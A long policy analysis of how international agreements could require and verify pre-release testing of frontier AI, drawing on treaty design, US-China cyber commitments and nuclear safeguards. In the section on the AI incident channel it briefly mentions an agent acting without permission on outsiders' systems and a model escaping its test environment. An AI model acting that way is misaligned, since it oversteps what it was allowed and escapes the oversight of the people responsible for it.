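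The Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer goes further. A two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members can tighten the schedule for phasing out a gas the treaty already covers. The new schedule binds all parties after six months, including any that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a new gas still requires ratification. Legislatures and courts can resist this kind of delegation. In 2006 a US appeals court held that the parties' later decisions on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce.

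A testing treaty could use the same division of labour but would need a faster version of it. Its main text could require governments to have frontier models tested before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An annex could set rules on reporting, access and secrecy. The tests themselves should be in a separate list, which a technical body could publish and which would take effect after, say, 30 days unless a third of the parties objected. But a government whose leading company was about to fail a new test would have a strong incentive to organise objections.

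The Council of Europe convention has no such mechanism, so an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. If 20 parties each had an independent 90% chance of accepting a change within three years, there would be a 12% chance that all of them accepted it in that time. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, which could include a protocol on testing, but states would have to ratify that too. Leaving is far easier, since a party can withdraw at any time by giving notice. Notice given on 5 December 2026 would take effect on 1 April 2027.

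### Three proposals for a treaty with testing duties

Several researchers have designed treaties that would do more. Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organisation that certifies countries instead of companies or models, much as an international aviation body audits how well each state supervises its airlines. Belfield (2025) proposes four institutions: stricter domestic regulation, an international agency to monitor it, an agreement on the trade in advanced chips, and a joint project by the United States and its allies to train frontier models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the proposals since 2023 and recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which a model's development may continue only while institutes are satisfied that it is safe enough.

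| | Certifying countries (Trager and others) | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and others) | Four institutions (Belfield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | National regulators, whose system an international organisation audits | AI institutes or other public bodies, with deep access to the model | National regulators, monitored by an international agency |
| What triggers action | A country's rules or supervision fall short of the international standard | Training above a compute threshold triggers tests, and a finding of unacceptable risk triggers a pause | Training above compute thresholds triggers domestic checks, and a country without certified regulation triggers trade limits |
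| What follows a failure | Certified countries restrict trade with the country in AI products, and possibly in specialised chips | The government in charge must have development paused | The regulator can hold back the model, and a country without certification cannot import advanced chips |

Certifying a country has the same advantage as recognising a medicines inspectorate, because the finding does not lapse with each new model. It also lets states penalise one another without relying on an international court. The trade restriction would have most effect on small and medium-sized economies, although the danger lies in the large ones. Few countries would readily stop buying AI products from the United States if its supervision failed an audit. Belfield's chip agreement has more leverage, since a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries make the most advanced chips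 and the machines that produce them. That leverage weakens as China develops its own. His fourth institution, an American-led project, is also hard to reconcile with an agency that China is supposed to trust, although he argues that such a project could be less threatening to rivals than one country working alone.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would act directly on the dangerous model, whether military or civilian. It would not exempt an international laboratory, whereas some other designs would let such a laboratory train models forbidden to everyone else. Accredited private firms would audit security and management, and cloud companies would have to report how much compute their customers use. But the government of the developer's country would have to enforce the pause on its own company, and the recommended provisions include no penalty if it refuses. In the inspection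 formula, detection could be excellent and the penalty for cheating close to zero. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and the sharing of benefits as the most promising incentives, so a treaty could add them.

They also set no voting rule for when institutes disagree, and the choice of rule matters. Suppose ten institutes test a model, and each has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous one and a 5% chance of judging a safe one dangerous. If their errors are independent, voting rules would compare as follows.

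| Institutes needed to order a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Over 99.9% | 40% |
| 3 of 10 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 6 of 10 | 63% | Almost 0% |

If stopping a model required a simple majority of institutes, more than a third of dangerous models would get through, while giving each institute a veto would stop two in five safe models. Real institutes share tools and mistakes, so adding testers would help less than if their errors were independent. Negotiators would probably still do better with a rule that lets a minority of more than one institute stop a model than with either a simple majority or individual vetoes.

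The proposals also differ widely on where regulation should begin. According to Scholefield and colleagues, suggested thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One draft would have the parties meet at least yearly in Geneva to revise the threshold, while other researchers want revisions every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues would leave the revisions to the institutes.

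All three designs depend on tests good enough to justify a halt. AISI has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, says that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be of little use to an attacker. He therefore wants tests whose results would persuade a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Other researchers would require developers to show that a model is safe, as other dangerous industries must, but concede that nobody yet knows how to prove it. A treaty that orders pauses has to decide who bears the burden of this uncertainty, which will remain a political choice even if benchmarks improve.

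### One central body or several

A treaty usually creates a body to run it, and several designers have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind as a model. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared centralised and fragmented arrangements in other fields. A central body can have more authority over states and companies, and it is cheaper for poor countries, which can send a single delegation. It can coordinate rules that would otherwise conflict, and it prevents forum shopping, in which a state chooses whichever organisation is most likely to give it what it wants.

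But central bodies are slow to create and change, and if a single institution fails or falls under an industry's influence, there is no other to take its place. They also face a choice between breadth and depth, because strict rules keep reluctant states out and rules weak enough for everyone to accept achieve little. Thompson and Verdier's member surplus is a version of the same problem. Cihon, Maas and Kemp think a well-designed central body would have advantages, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

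Other critics doubt that governments could create a central body at all. Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, pointed to competition between the great powers and how painstaking negotiations would be. They expect different groups of states to join different initiatives, with non-binding agreements perhaps leading to treaties later. Villalobos and Maas worry instead that states will adopt narrow treaties that do not fit together. They favour a framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and set up a conference of parties, then add specific protocols. To reduce the risk that the protocols are never adopted, they advise listing them in the convention with a timetable. The Council of Europe's drafters used the framework approach but did not include such a list.

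The case for a single testing body is strongest for setting thresholds, because a developer could respond to conflicting thresholds by moving its training to the most lenient member. It is weakest for running the tests, because several institutes testing in different ways can catch one another's mistakes.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United Nations has begun to centralise discussion of AI, but the two bodies it has created for this cannot demand access to a model or adopt binding rules. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, and both deal only with civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and summarises scientific evidence once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to talk, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members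 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

That vote was consistent with the earlier American position. In September 2025 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, noted in *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* that Trump rejected calls to slow frontier development and considered his own leadership sufficient protection. It advised keeping expectations low for his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, but hoped that the two leaders could lay the ground for later coordination.

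Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi's position sounds closer to support for a treaty, and China has also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation based in Shanghai. But a government can endorse human control of AI without giving foreign testers access to its companies.

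The American position leaves more room for a treaty than its language suggests. The administration already reviews frontier models before release, under a scheme that the German Marshall Fund calls voluntary only in name. It objects to others making release decisions, so a treaty that left those decisions to each government and covered only what governments must tell one another would be easier to propose. Europe is the most willing to be bound, as its lone ratification shows, and Britain also favours common safety standards. Support for binding rules is therefore strongest among the governments with the fewest frontier developers.

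### The case for a treaty and the objections

The strongest case for a treaty is that it can include rivals, bind future governments and authorise inspections, none of which memoranda between institutes do. A dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever built it, so testing agreements among allies miss the models that the allies can least observe. Rivals have accepted inspection by treaty before: the United States and Russia both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and let foreign inspectors watch them destroy their stockpiles. A treaty also binds the state whoever governs it, and under the Vienna Convention a party cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. With a domestic law behind it, a treaty can authorise an inspector to enter a private site and examine records. Had such a treaty covered access in September 2026, the White House's request to withhold models from Britain could have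 breached international law.

The record also supports a less hopeful reading about rivals, in which states join only once they have decided they can do without the weapon. By 1993 the United States and Russia had little use for their chemical stockpiles, but no leading government thinks of frontier AI that way. If the aim is to bind Washington and Beijing, they could also sign a bilateral treaty without the other 190 or so states, an option that the campaign group PauseAI and others consider more feasible in the short term. This is a good argument against waiting for a universal treaty, but it weakens once capable models are cheaper to train and developers in many other countries could do harm.

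A treaty's terms also affect which states can join. Under the Council of Europe convention, a non-member state that did not help negotiate the text can join only after the convention is in force, by invitation, and with the unanimous consent of the parties. A single party could therefore keep China out. Negotiators who want rival states in a testing treaty have to invite them at the mandate stage, although their presence will slow the talks and weaken the terms.

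A treaty binds later governments only until they withdraw. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, two months before a change of president, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. But the Open Skies Treaty required six months' notice, and the American government had to announce and defend its decision, whereas AISI lost access in September 2026 without notice. Leading open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier in cyber ability by about six months, so a notice period of that length would give partners time to prepare before a closed model's abilities became freely available. That benefit would be lost if the treaty also let a party suspend cooperation immediately on national security grounds.

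The authority to inspect is the most valuable thing a treaty could add, but also the hardest to use. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but none has done so since the convention took effect in 1997. Accusing a powerful state is risky, and the accuser is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. Routine inspections have worked much better, partly because they involve no accusation. In July 2023, inspectors confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile. An AI treaty would do well to rely mainly on routine inspections and to trigger extra ones automatically, for example when a company's reported compute does not match its electricity use.

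Even routine visits would be harder to arrange for AI. A chemical inspector can check for listed substances without learning much about a company's commercial plans, but model weights and training methods are an AI company's most valuable secrets. Scholefield and colleagues rank chips that could report on their own use as currently the least feasible way to verify a treaty, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial records. The more feasible methods can show that a large data centre exists and roughly how much hardware it holds, but not whether a company tested its model honestly.

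*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) combined 82 of the better studies of treaties' effects and found that treaties generally fell short of their aims. Treaties on trade and finance were the main exception, and enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed likely to improve results. Because states choose which treaties to join and how strong to make them, such studies cannot easily separate a treaty's effects from the reasons for signing it. The findings still favour Trager's trade restrictions and Belfield's chip agreement over a pause that each government is trusted to impose on itself.

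## Getting promises kept without a court: cyber norms

Max Schrems could bring down two data agreements because a court had power over the European Commission. Most promises between governments have no such court to enforce them. No judge can order China to stop stealing trade secrets or the United States to let Britain test a model. Governments know this problem from cyberspace, where a state that breaks a promise usually does so in secret and denies it afterwards.

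### Raising the cost of a breach

Every penalty depends on someone noticing the breach and working out who was responsible, a step investigators call attribution. After a hack, they search the victim's network for malicious software and traces of the servers it contacted. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, describes four kinds of evidence its analysts weigh: the scale and skill of the operation, whether its tools are rare or widely available, slips such as language settings left in the software, and who the victims were. Intruders can plant false clues, but they also make mistakes that expose the deception. Analysts rarely find conclusive proof, so they build confidence by accumulating evidence.

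A government or company can then name the culprit in public. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant, which FireEye soon bought, traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Exposure forces hackers to replace tools and servers, though not always all of them. After a report exposed its favourite tool in late 2014, one group that FireEye tracked built new tools but kept using some old ones. Exposure also builds political support for stronger measures. It is less effective at embarrassing a government, which can deny everything or make accusations of its own. In 2015 a Chinese security company published its own report on OceanLotus, a hacking campaign against China. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quoted a Chinese article that welcomed the chance to confront other countries with such evidence.

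Prosecutors can go further and charge individuals. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial cyber espionage. The officers stayed in China and never stood trial. Canadian police had already arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, when he was charged that August with helping to steal data on American military aircraft. He pleaded guilty in an American court in March 2016. An indictment therefore mainly punishes people who travel abroad, but it also makes public what prosecutors think they could prove.

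Sanctions can affect people who never leave their own country. A US executive order of April 2015 allowed the government to freeze the property of foreign hackers and of companies that knowingly used stolen trade secrets. Including companies matters because those that profit from theft have assets and customers abroad to lose. Sanctions also hurt businesses in the country that imposes them and invite retaliation, so threatening them is often more useful than imposing them.

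Any government can withdraw cooperation without legal process, but doing so also harms that government. After the 2014 indictments, China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues and so lost a forum where it could have pressed its own complaints about American spying.

In terms of the inspection formula, investigation and attribution raise the chance of detection, and the other measures raise what a cheat loses.

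### What Obama and Xi agreed

On 30 August 2015 the Washington Post reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals over cyber theft. In mid-September Obama told business leaders that the measures would put "significant strains on the bilateral relationship" if the two sides did not resolve the problem. Xi was due in Washington later that month and sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced an agreement.

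Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property to give its own companies an advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, to hold ministerial meetings twice a year, and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. China made similar promises about commercial theft to Britain that October and to the rest of the G20 in November.

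The central promise is narrow in two ways. It allows spying for national security, which suited the United States as much as China, so whether a theft breaks the promise depends on the hacker's purpose. FireEye notes that some data, such as navigation technology, could serve either military or commercial ends, and that investigators often cannot tell which was intended without seeing how the thief used it. The word "knowingly" also lets a government disown hackers it tolerates. The agreement did not define theft, provide for inspections or state a penalty.

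### Counting intrusions

To find out what had changed, FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests, and counted each time one of them got into a victim's network between early 2013 and mid-2016. The data came from its own investigations, monitoring service and security products. The company had 3,100 customers in 67 countries by June 2015, according to Weedon's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2015).

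It found 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries, and plotted how many were active each month. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports a 90% fall in two years, and that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

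The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought somebody might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. FireEye analyst Will Glass told FCW that the company was not saying China was "packing up and going home".

FireEye's counts are least reliable for the months after the agreement, because victims often discover an intrusion long after it begins. Mandiant's investigators put the median delay at 146 days in 2015. If the delay stayed that long, then when FireEye published its figures in June 2016, victims would not yet have noticed most of the intrusions that began after January. Victims had much more time to discover intrusions from 2014 and early 2015, so there is stronger evidence for the early decline than for the later one. A low count may also mean that hackers had learned to avoid FireEye's products.

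FireEye also described ten sets of intrusions into American, European and Asian companies that continued past September 2015 or started later. The intruders installed hidden entry points, stole passwords and in some cases packaged files for removal, but FireEye did not report seeing them take business secrets out after the agreement. It is hard to say whether this amounted to compliance, since the agreement prohibited theft but not intrusion. A senior American official declined to say that China was fully complying, according to a Reuters story that NDTV carried.

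### Did the agreement cause the fall?

The agreement cannot have caused a decline that began a year earlier. American pressure might have, because the count was still above 70 in the month before the May 2014 indictments and began to fall soon after. Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, named the threat of sanctions as one of several causes.

But Chinese politics could also explain the timing. Xi took charge of a new central body for internet security in February 2014 and was cracking down on officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own benefit. If some army hackers were stealing for paying companies on the side, that campaign would have reduced commercial theft without American involvement. Xi's military reforms also brought cyber units under tighter central control, which tends to make operations fewer and more careful.

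More detailed figures could help separate these explanations. If American pressure caused the decline, intrusions should have fallen more in the United States than in countries that had made no threats, and more against commercial targets than government ones. If the reforms caused it, the fall should have been more even. FireEye published only the combined monthly total, and the blogger emptywheel (2016) complained that the company gave no detail on where the decline had occurred.

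Later events are evidence against a lasting effect. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security company with stealing from Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble. They dated the Trimble theft to January 2016, four months after the agreement. The charges did not accuse the Chinese government, so they did not prove a breach. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still using cyber intrusions to obtain American commercial secrets. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two hackers who, it said, worked with China's Ministry of State Security and had stolen from at least 45 technology companies. American officials said this violated the 2015 commitment, and Britain accused China of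 breaking its promise to Britain too.

The heaviest penalty that followed was the tariffs the United States imposed on Chinese goods from July 2018. Cyber theft was only one of the Trade Representative's findings behind them, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2020 that the tariffs broke trade rules. The United States also reportedly dropped plans for sanctions over the hacking charged in December 2018 to protect its trade talks, an example of how enforcing one promise can compete with other things a government wants from the same partner.

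The agreement probably recorded a change already under way and, while the threat of sanctions was recent, gave Beijing a reason not to reverse it. The threat mattered more than the text, but the text gave American officials in 2018 an agreed standard to accuse China of breaking. The meetings meant to review compliance took place three times before the Trump administration replaced them with a new dialogue, which met once.

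### Norms for states and treaties against criminals

This kind of bilateral pressure requires a government as strong as the American one. Weaker states have looked to the United Nations. In July 2015, UN experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, attack its emergency response teams, or knowingly let attackers use their territory. They should help states under attack that request it, protect supply chains and report software weaknesses responsibly.

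On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by these norms. On the same day hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Britain and the United States later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers in October 2020.

An open-ended working group, in which every UN member could take part, discussed the norms from 2021 to July 2025. It set up a directory of contact points so that a state under attack knows whom to call, and more than 100 states joined. Its final report created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, with regular meetings and working groups on specific problems. The Global Mechanism also decides by consensus, so a state accused of a breach can block any finding against itself.

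The treaties deal mostly with a different problem, cybercrime. Under the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, parties must make hacking and online fraud crimes, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help one another's investigators. Police who fear that a suspect's data will disappear can use a 24-hour contact point to ask their counterparts abroad to have it preserved. The provider must then keep the data for at least 60 days to allow time for a formal request. Russia regarded one article, on reaching data stored abroad, as a threat to its sovereignty and never joined. In 2019 it persuaded the UN General Assembly to start work on a UN cybercrime convention, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024.

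| | UN norms (2015) | Budapest Convention (2001) | UN cybercrime convention (Hanoi, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding since 2004 | Binding after 40 ratifications |
| Members | All UN members called on to follow them | About 80 parties, including the US, but not China, Russia or India | 72 signatories in Hanoi, including China, Russia and the EU, but not the US |
| Whose conduct | States | Criminals | Criminals |
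| Main duties | Spare critical infrastructure, help states under attack | Criminalise hacking, secure and share evidence | Similar, plus sharing evidence on any serious crime |
| Practical use | Directory of contact points | Contact network, model for national laws | Too new to judge |
| After a breach | Individual states attribute and impose sanctions | A committee reviews parties' laws, and parties negotiate | Parties review progress, and disputes can go to arbitration unless a party opts out |

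The Budapest Convention works better than the norms, but it requires much less self-restraint. Helping a foreign police force catch a fraudster takes little from a government, which expects the same help in return, while ending attacks on its enemies' power grids means giving up a weapon. This difference would be enough to explain the difference in results, even though the treaty is also binding and the norms are not. Human rights groups fear that governments will use the UN convention's broad rules on evidence against journalists and dissidents, so a state that refuses a request for evidence may be protecting someone from persecution rather than breaking its word.

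This suggests that China and the United States could cooperate against criminals who misuse AI models long before they agree to restrain their own developers. Such cooperation would be useful, but it would not be evidence that either country would keep a promise about testing.

### What pooled studies of treaties found

Individual cases such as these can mislead, but the 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues combined results from many treaties and found that treaties mostly fall short of their aims. Steven Hoffman explains in an account for Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine, according to an interview with Hoffman in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, and the analysis covered 53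 treaties. The team converted the results to a common scale, averaged them, and checked whether the average varied with a treaty's subject and design.

Treaties worked in trade and finance, but their results were mostly disappointing for the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security. Enforcement mechanisms seemed likely to improve these results. The Global Strategy Lab, Hoffman's research centre, adds that mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. It concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they contain enforcement mechanisms.

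The finding on transparency is not very surprising, because better detection will not deter a party that faces no consequences when caught. A treaty could still need reporting duties to make its penalties work, and comparing treaty features one at a time would miss that. Enforcement can also happen without a court. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan for a related review, lists "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism alongside fines and legal penalties. The 2022 study found that successful treaties seemed to work more through socialization and shared norms than through slow legal change.

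The study covers 53 treaties, about 0.02% of the more than 250,000 in existence, and researchers tend to study those with good statistics. Security treaties are harder to measure because datasets don't record attacks that never happened. A more serious problem is that states choose which treaties to sign, which can distort the results in either direction. Comparing Chinese hacking before and after September 2015, for example, would credit the agreement with a decline that began in 2014. States also sign human rights treaties under foreign pressure with no intention of complying, which can make a treaty look less effective than it is. Enforcement provisions can look more effective than they are, because states may accept them only where they expect to comply. The study is therefore good evidence that signing a treaty is often not enough, but weaker evidence that adding penalties to a given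 treaty would make it work.

### The American–Chinese AI channel

In September 2026 the United States and China made a promise about AI that, like the 2015 agreement, was brief. Their officials had already discussed AI alongside trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those exchanges as candid and constructive. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the results. The two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

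The Chinese version is almost the same, but it uses "AI" throughout and sets the next exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) adds no further terms. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two names probably refer to the same thing, but the two governments did not publish a shared definition of an incident under either name.

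According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. But neither government has published how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert, who will staff the channel or what will happen afterwards. There is no penalty for staying silent, and it is unclear which agency is in charge. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led earlier AI talks for the American side, while China treated AI as part of stabilising relations generally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In autumn 2026 Bessent has been the dialogue's main public voice.

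Political backing for the dialogue was weak from the start. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that within days of the visit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, observed that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of it.

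The November round was supposed to add substance. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a 10 November speech in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also expected testing methods and the alert channel to feature at the Shenzhen summit.

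The leaders met there on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that this covered "any military decisions" and then that it covered only "major military actions", which is a much smaller promise. The agreement builds on one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither Trump nor Bessent was reported to have announced an exchange of testing methods, a staffed channel or a threshold for alerts.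 Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

So by early December there was only an agreement to create the channel. That is still worth something, since the 2015 agreement began with little more. But announcing a hotline does not make it work. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two ministries had had a direct line since 2008. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has a better reputation, and its operators send each other test messages every hour. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, similarly argues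 that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they need the line. A monthly test message with a named officer at each end would take little effort and would quickly show if one side had stopped answering.

The threshold is harder to write. The accident at AISI in July 2026 caused no harm that AISI could find, so a rule that required harm would not have applied. A rule covering any agent that acts without permission on an outsider's systems would have applied both to that accident and to the break-in at Hugging Face that month. The rule also needs to specify which side must give warning of an incident. AISI's accident involved American models in a British laboratory. Under Bessent's description of incidents involving a side's own models, Washington would have had to warn Beijing, but under a rule based on territory, neither government would have had to warn the other.

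Governments solved a similar problem after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By September states had agreed on an early notification convention, which took effect that October. A party must notify other states if an accident at one of its nuclear sites may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety there. The United States and China both belong to it. The convention is a useful template for setting a notification threshold, but its enforcement depends partly on every government knowing that a neighbour's instruments will probably detect a large release. A model that escapes its test environment produces no comparable physical signal.

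### Who could see a broken promise to test

A victim of cyber theft has the evidence on its own network and a reason to look for it, whereas an untested model has no victim until something goes wrong, and the developer holds the evidence. What outsiders could see depends on what was promised.

| Promise | What a breach looks like | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Test every frontier model before release | A model goes on sale with no test | Anyone who compares the release with the institute's register |
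| Test it thoroughly | Few attempts, weak prompts or a small budget | Holders of the test logs, and outsiders who repeat the test after release |
| Hold the model back until the tests finish | Staff or favoured customers use it for months beforehand | Employees, those customers and cloud providers |
| Warn a partner of serious incidents | Silence | The victim, if it can trace an attack to a particular model |

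Repeating a test is the closest equivalent to FireEye's work, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 showed that foreign institutes can examine a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission. However, even two careful institutes can get different results by chance. Suppose a developer reports no successes in ten attempts at a simulated attack, and a foreign institute later puts the model's success rate at 30%. If that rate is right, an honest tester would still see no successes in ten attempts about 2.8% of the time. The developer's report is therefore suspicious but not conclusive, and the developer can also argue that the institute used better prompts. With 50 attempts, chance would produce no successes only about once in 55 million tests, leaving the developer only the argument about prompts. Promises to test should therefore set a minimum number of attempts and require the developer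 to keep its prompts and logs.

Someone also needs a reason to investigate. FireEye's customers paid it to find intruders, and its reports were good publicity. No customer has the same reason to pay for checks on whether a foreign developer ran its tests, although public buyers and insurers might if they required proof of testing before buying or insuring a product. Governments with strong institutes can check for themselves, but their accusations will carry less weight abroad. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes two governments that each see the other as the problem, and neither is likely to accept its rival's test results as neutral.

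Even good evidence of what a company did does not show what its government knew or intended. FireEye often could not tell how far the Chinese state directed the groups it tracked, and the word "knowingly" in the 2015 agreement made that uncertainty an excuse. Frontier developers are mostly private firms, so a government that promised not to knowingly permit untested releases could say that its company had misled it. A testing agreement should instead have each government promise that the tests will take place. Its partner would then need to prove only that no adequate test happened, whether through negligence or by design.

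## Combining bilateral agreements with a treaty

Bilateral agreements can come before a treaty or build on one. Inspections of civilian nuclear plants began as a condition of American supply deals and later became a duty under a treaty that almost every state has joined. Aviation authorities rely on each other through bilateral agreements that build on a worldwide convention. For AI, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some scholars expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions rather than a single agency.

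### From supply deals to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1954 the United States changed its law so that it could share civilian nuclear technology, according to an IAEA chronology. By the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries (Fischer, 2007). These countries received reactors and fuel, and in return they accepted safeguards, which are inspections and records that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. At first, American officials carried out the inspections.

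The IAEA's 1957 statute allowed the agency to apply safeguards to any bilateral arrangement if the parties asked it to. This clause required little at the time but became very important later. The agency's board approved its first safeguards agreement in January 1959, for one small Japanese reactor. The discussions took so long that supporters of a standard system cited them as proof that the agency needed one. The board adopted one in 1961. To get it approved, supporters accepted at least a week's notice before each routine inspection and let the host government choose the inspectors' airport and route.

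The Soviet Union had called the safeguards a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries, but in 1963 it began to support them. Fischer's explanations include the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet quarrel with China and, above all, fear of West Germany's nuclear programme. The board could then extend the system to almost every type of plant, and the United States began handing its inspections over to the agency. This avoided a lot of duplication, since five suppliers each inspecting the same 40 customers would have needed 200 inspection agreements, while a single agency would have needed 40.

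The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, turned this practice into a general duty, which members carried out through new bilateral agreements. Each member without nuclear weapons had to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA within 18 months of joining. These agreements had to cover all of a country's nuclear material, whereas earlier ones covered only a particular reactor or fuel shipment. Members could supply nuclear material to non-members only under safeguards. West Germany, Italy, Japan and others ratified the treaty in 1975 and 1976, after the IAEA had agreed to combine its inspections with those that Europe and Japan already ran.

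### Why it worked, and what it missed

The United States had technology that other countries wanted and could refuse to sell it. India and its supporters distrusted inspections, and accepted them only when it became clear that the United States would not sell without them. Moscow and Washington also shared an interest in keeping West Germany from building a bomb. By the time they negotiated the treaty, the agency had a tested inspection system to build on.

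Industrial countries without nuclear weapons still objected that inspections would burden their companies and expose their secrets, while American and British rivals would not be inspected. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA, which helped win those countries over.

Nuclear suppliers wanted to inspect their customers, but most governments that want to test frontier AI are customers who want to inspect the supplier. The United States could copy the nuclear sequence for chips by selling advanced ones only to countries that agree to test the models they train on them. This would not open American models to testing by other countries. That would require a counterpart to the 1967 offer, in which the United States and Britain volunteered their own civilian nuclear facilities for inspection after deciding they wanted a treaty.

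The nuclear sequence of bilateral agreements followed by a treaty also left large gaps. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor after India promised to use it peacefully, but did not require inspections. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. In 1980, the countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty included India, China, France, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. Iraq and North Korea had also received research reactors, according to PNNL, an American national laboratory.

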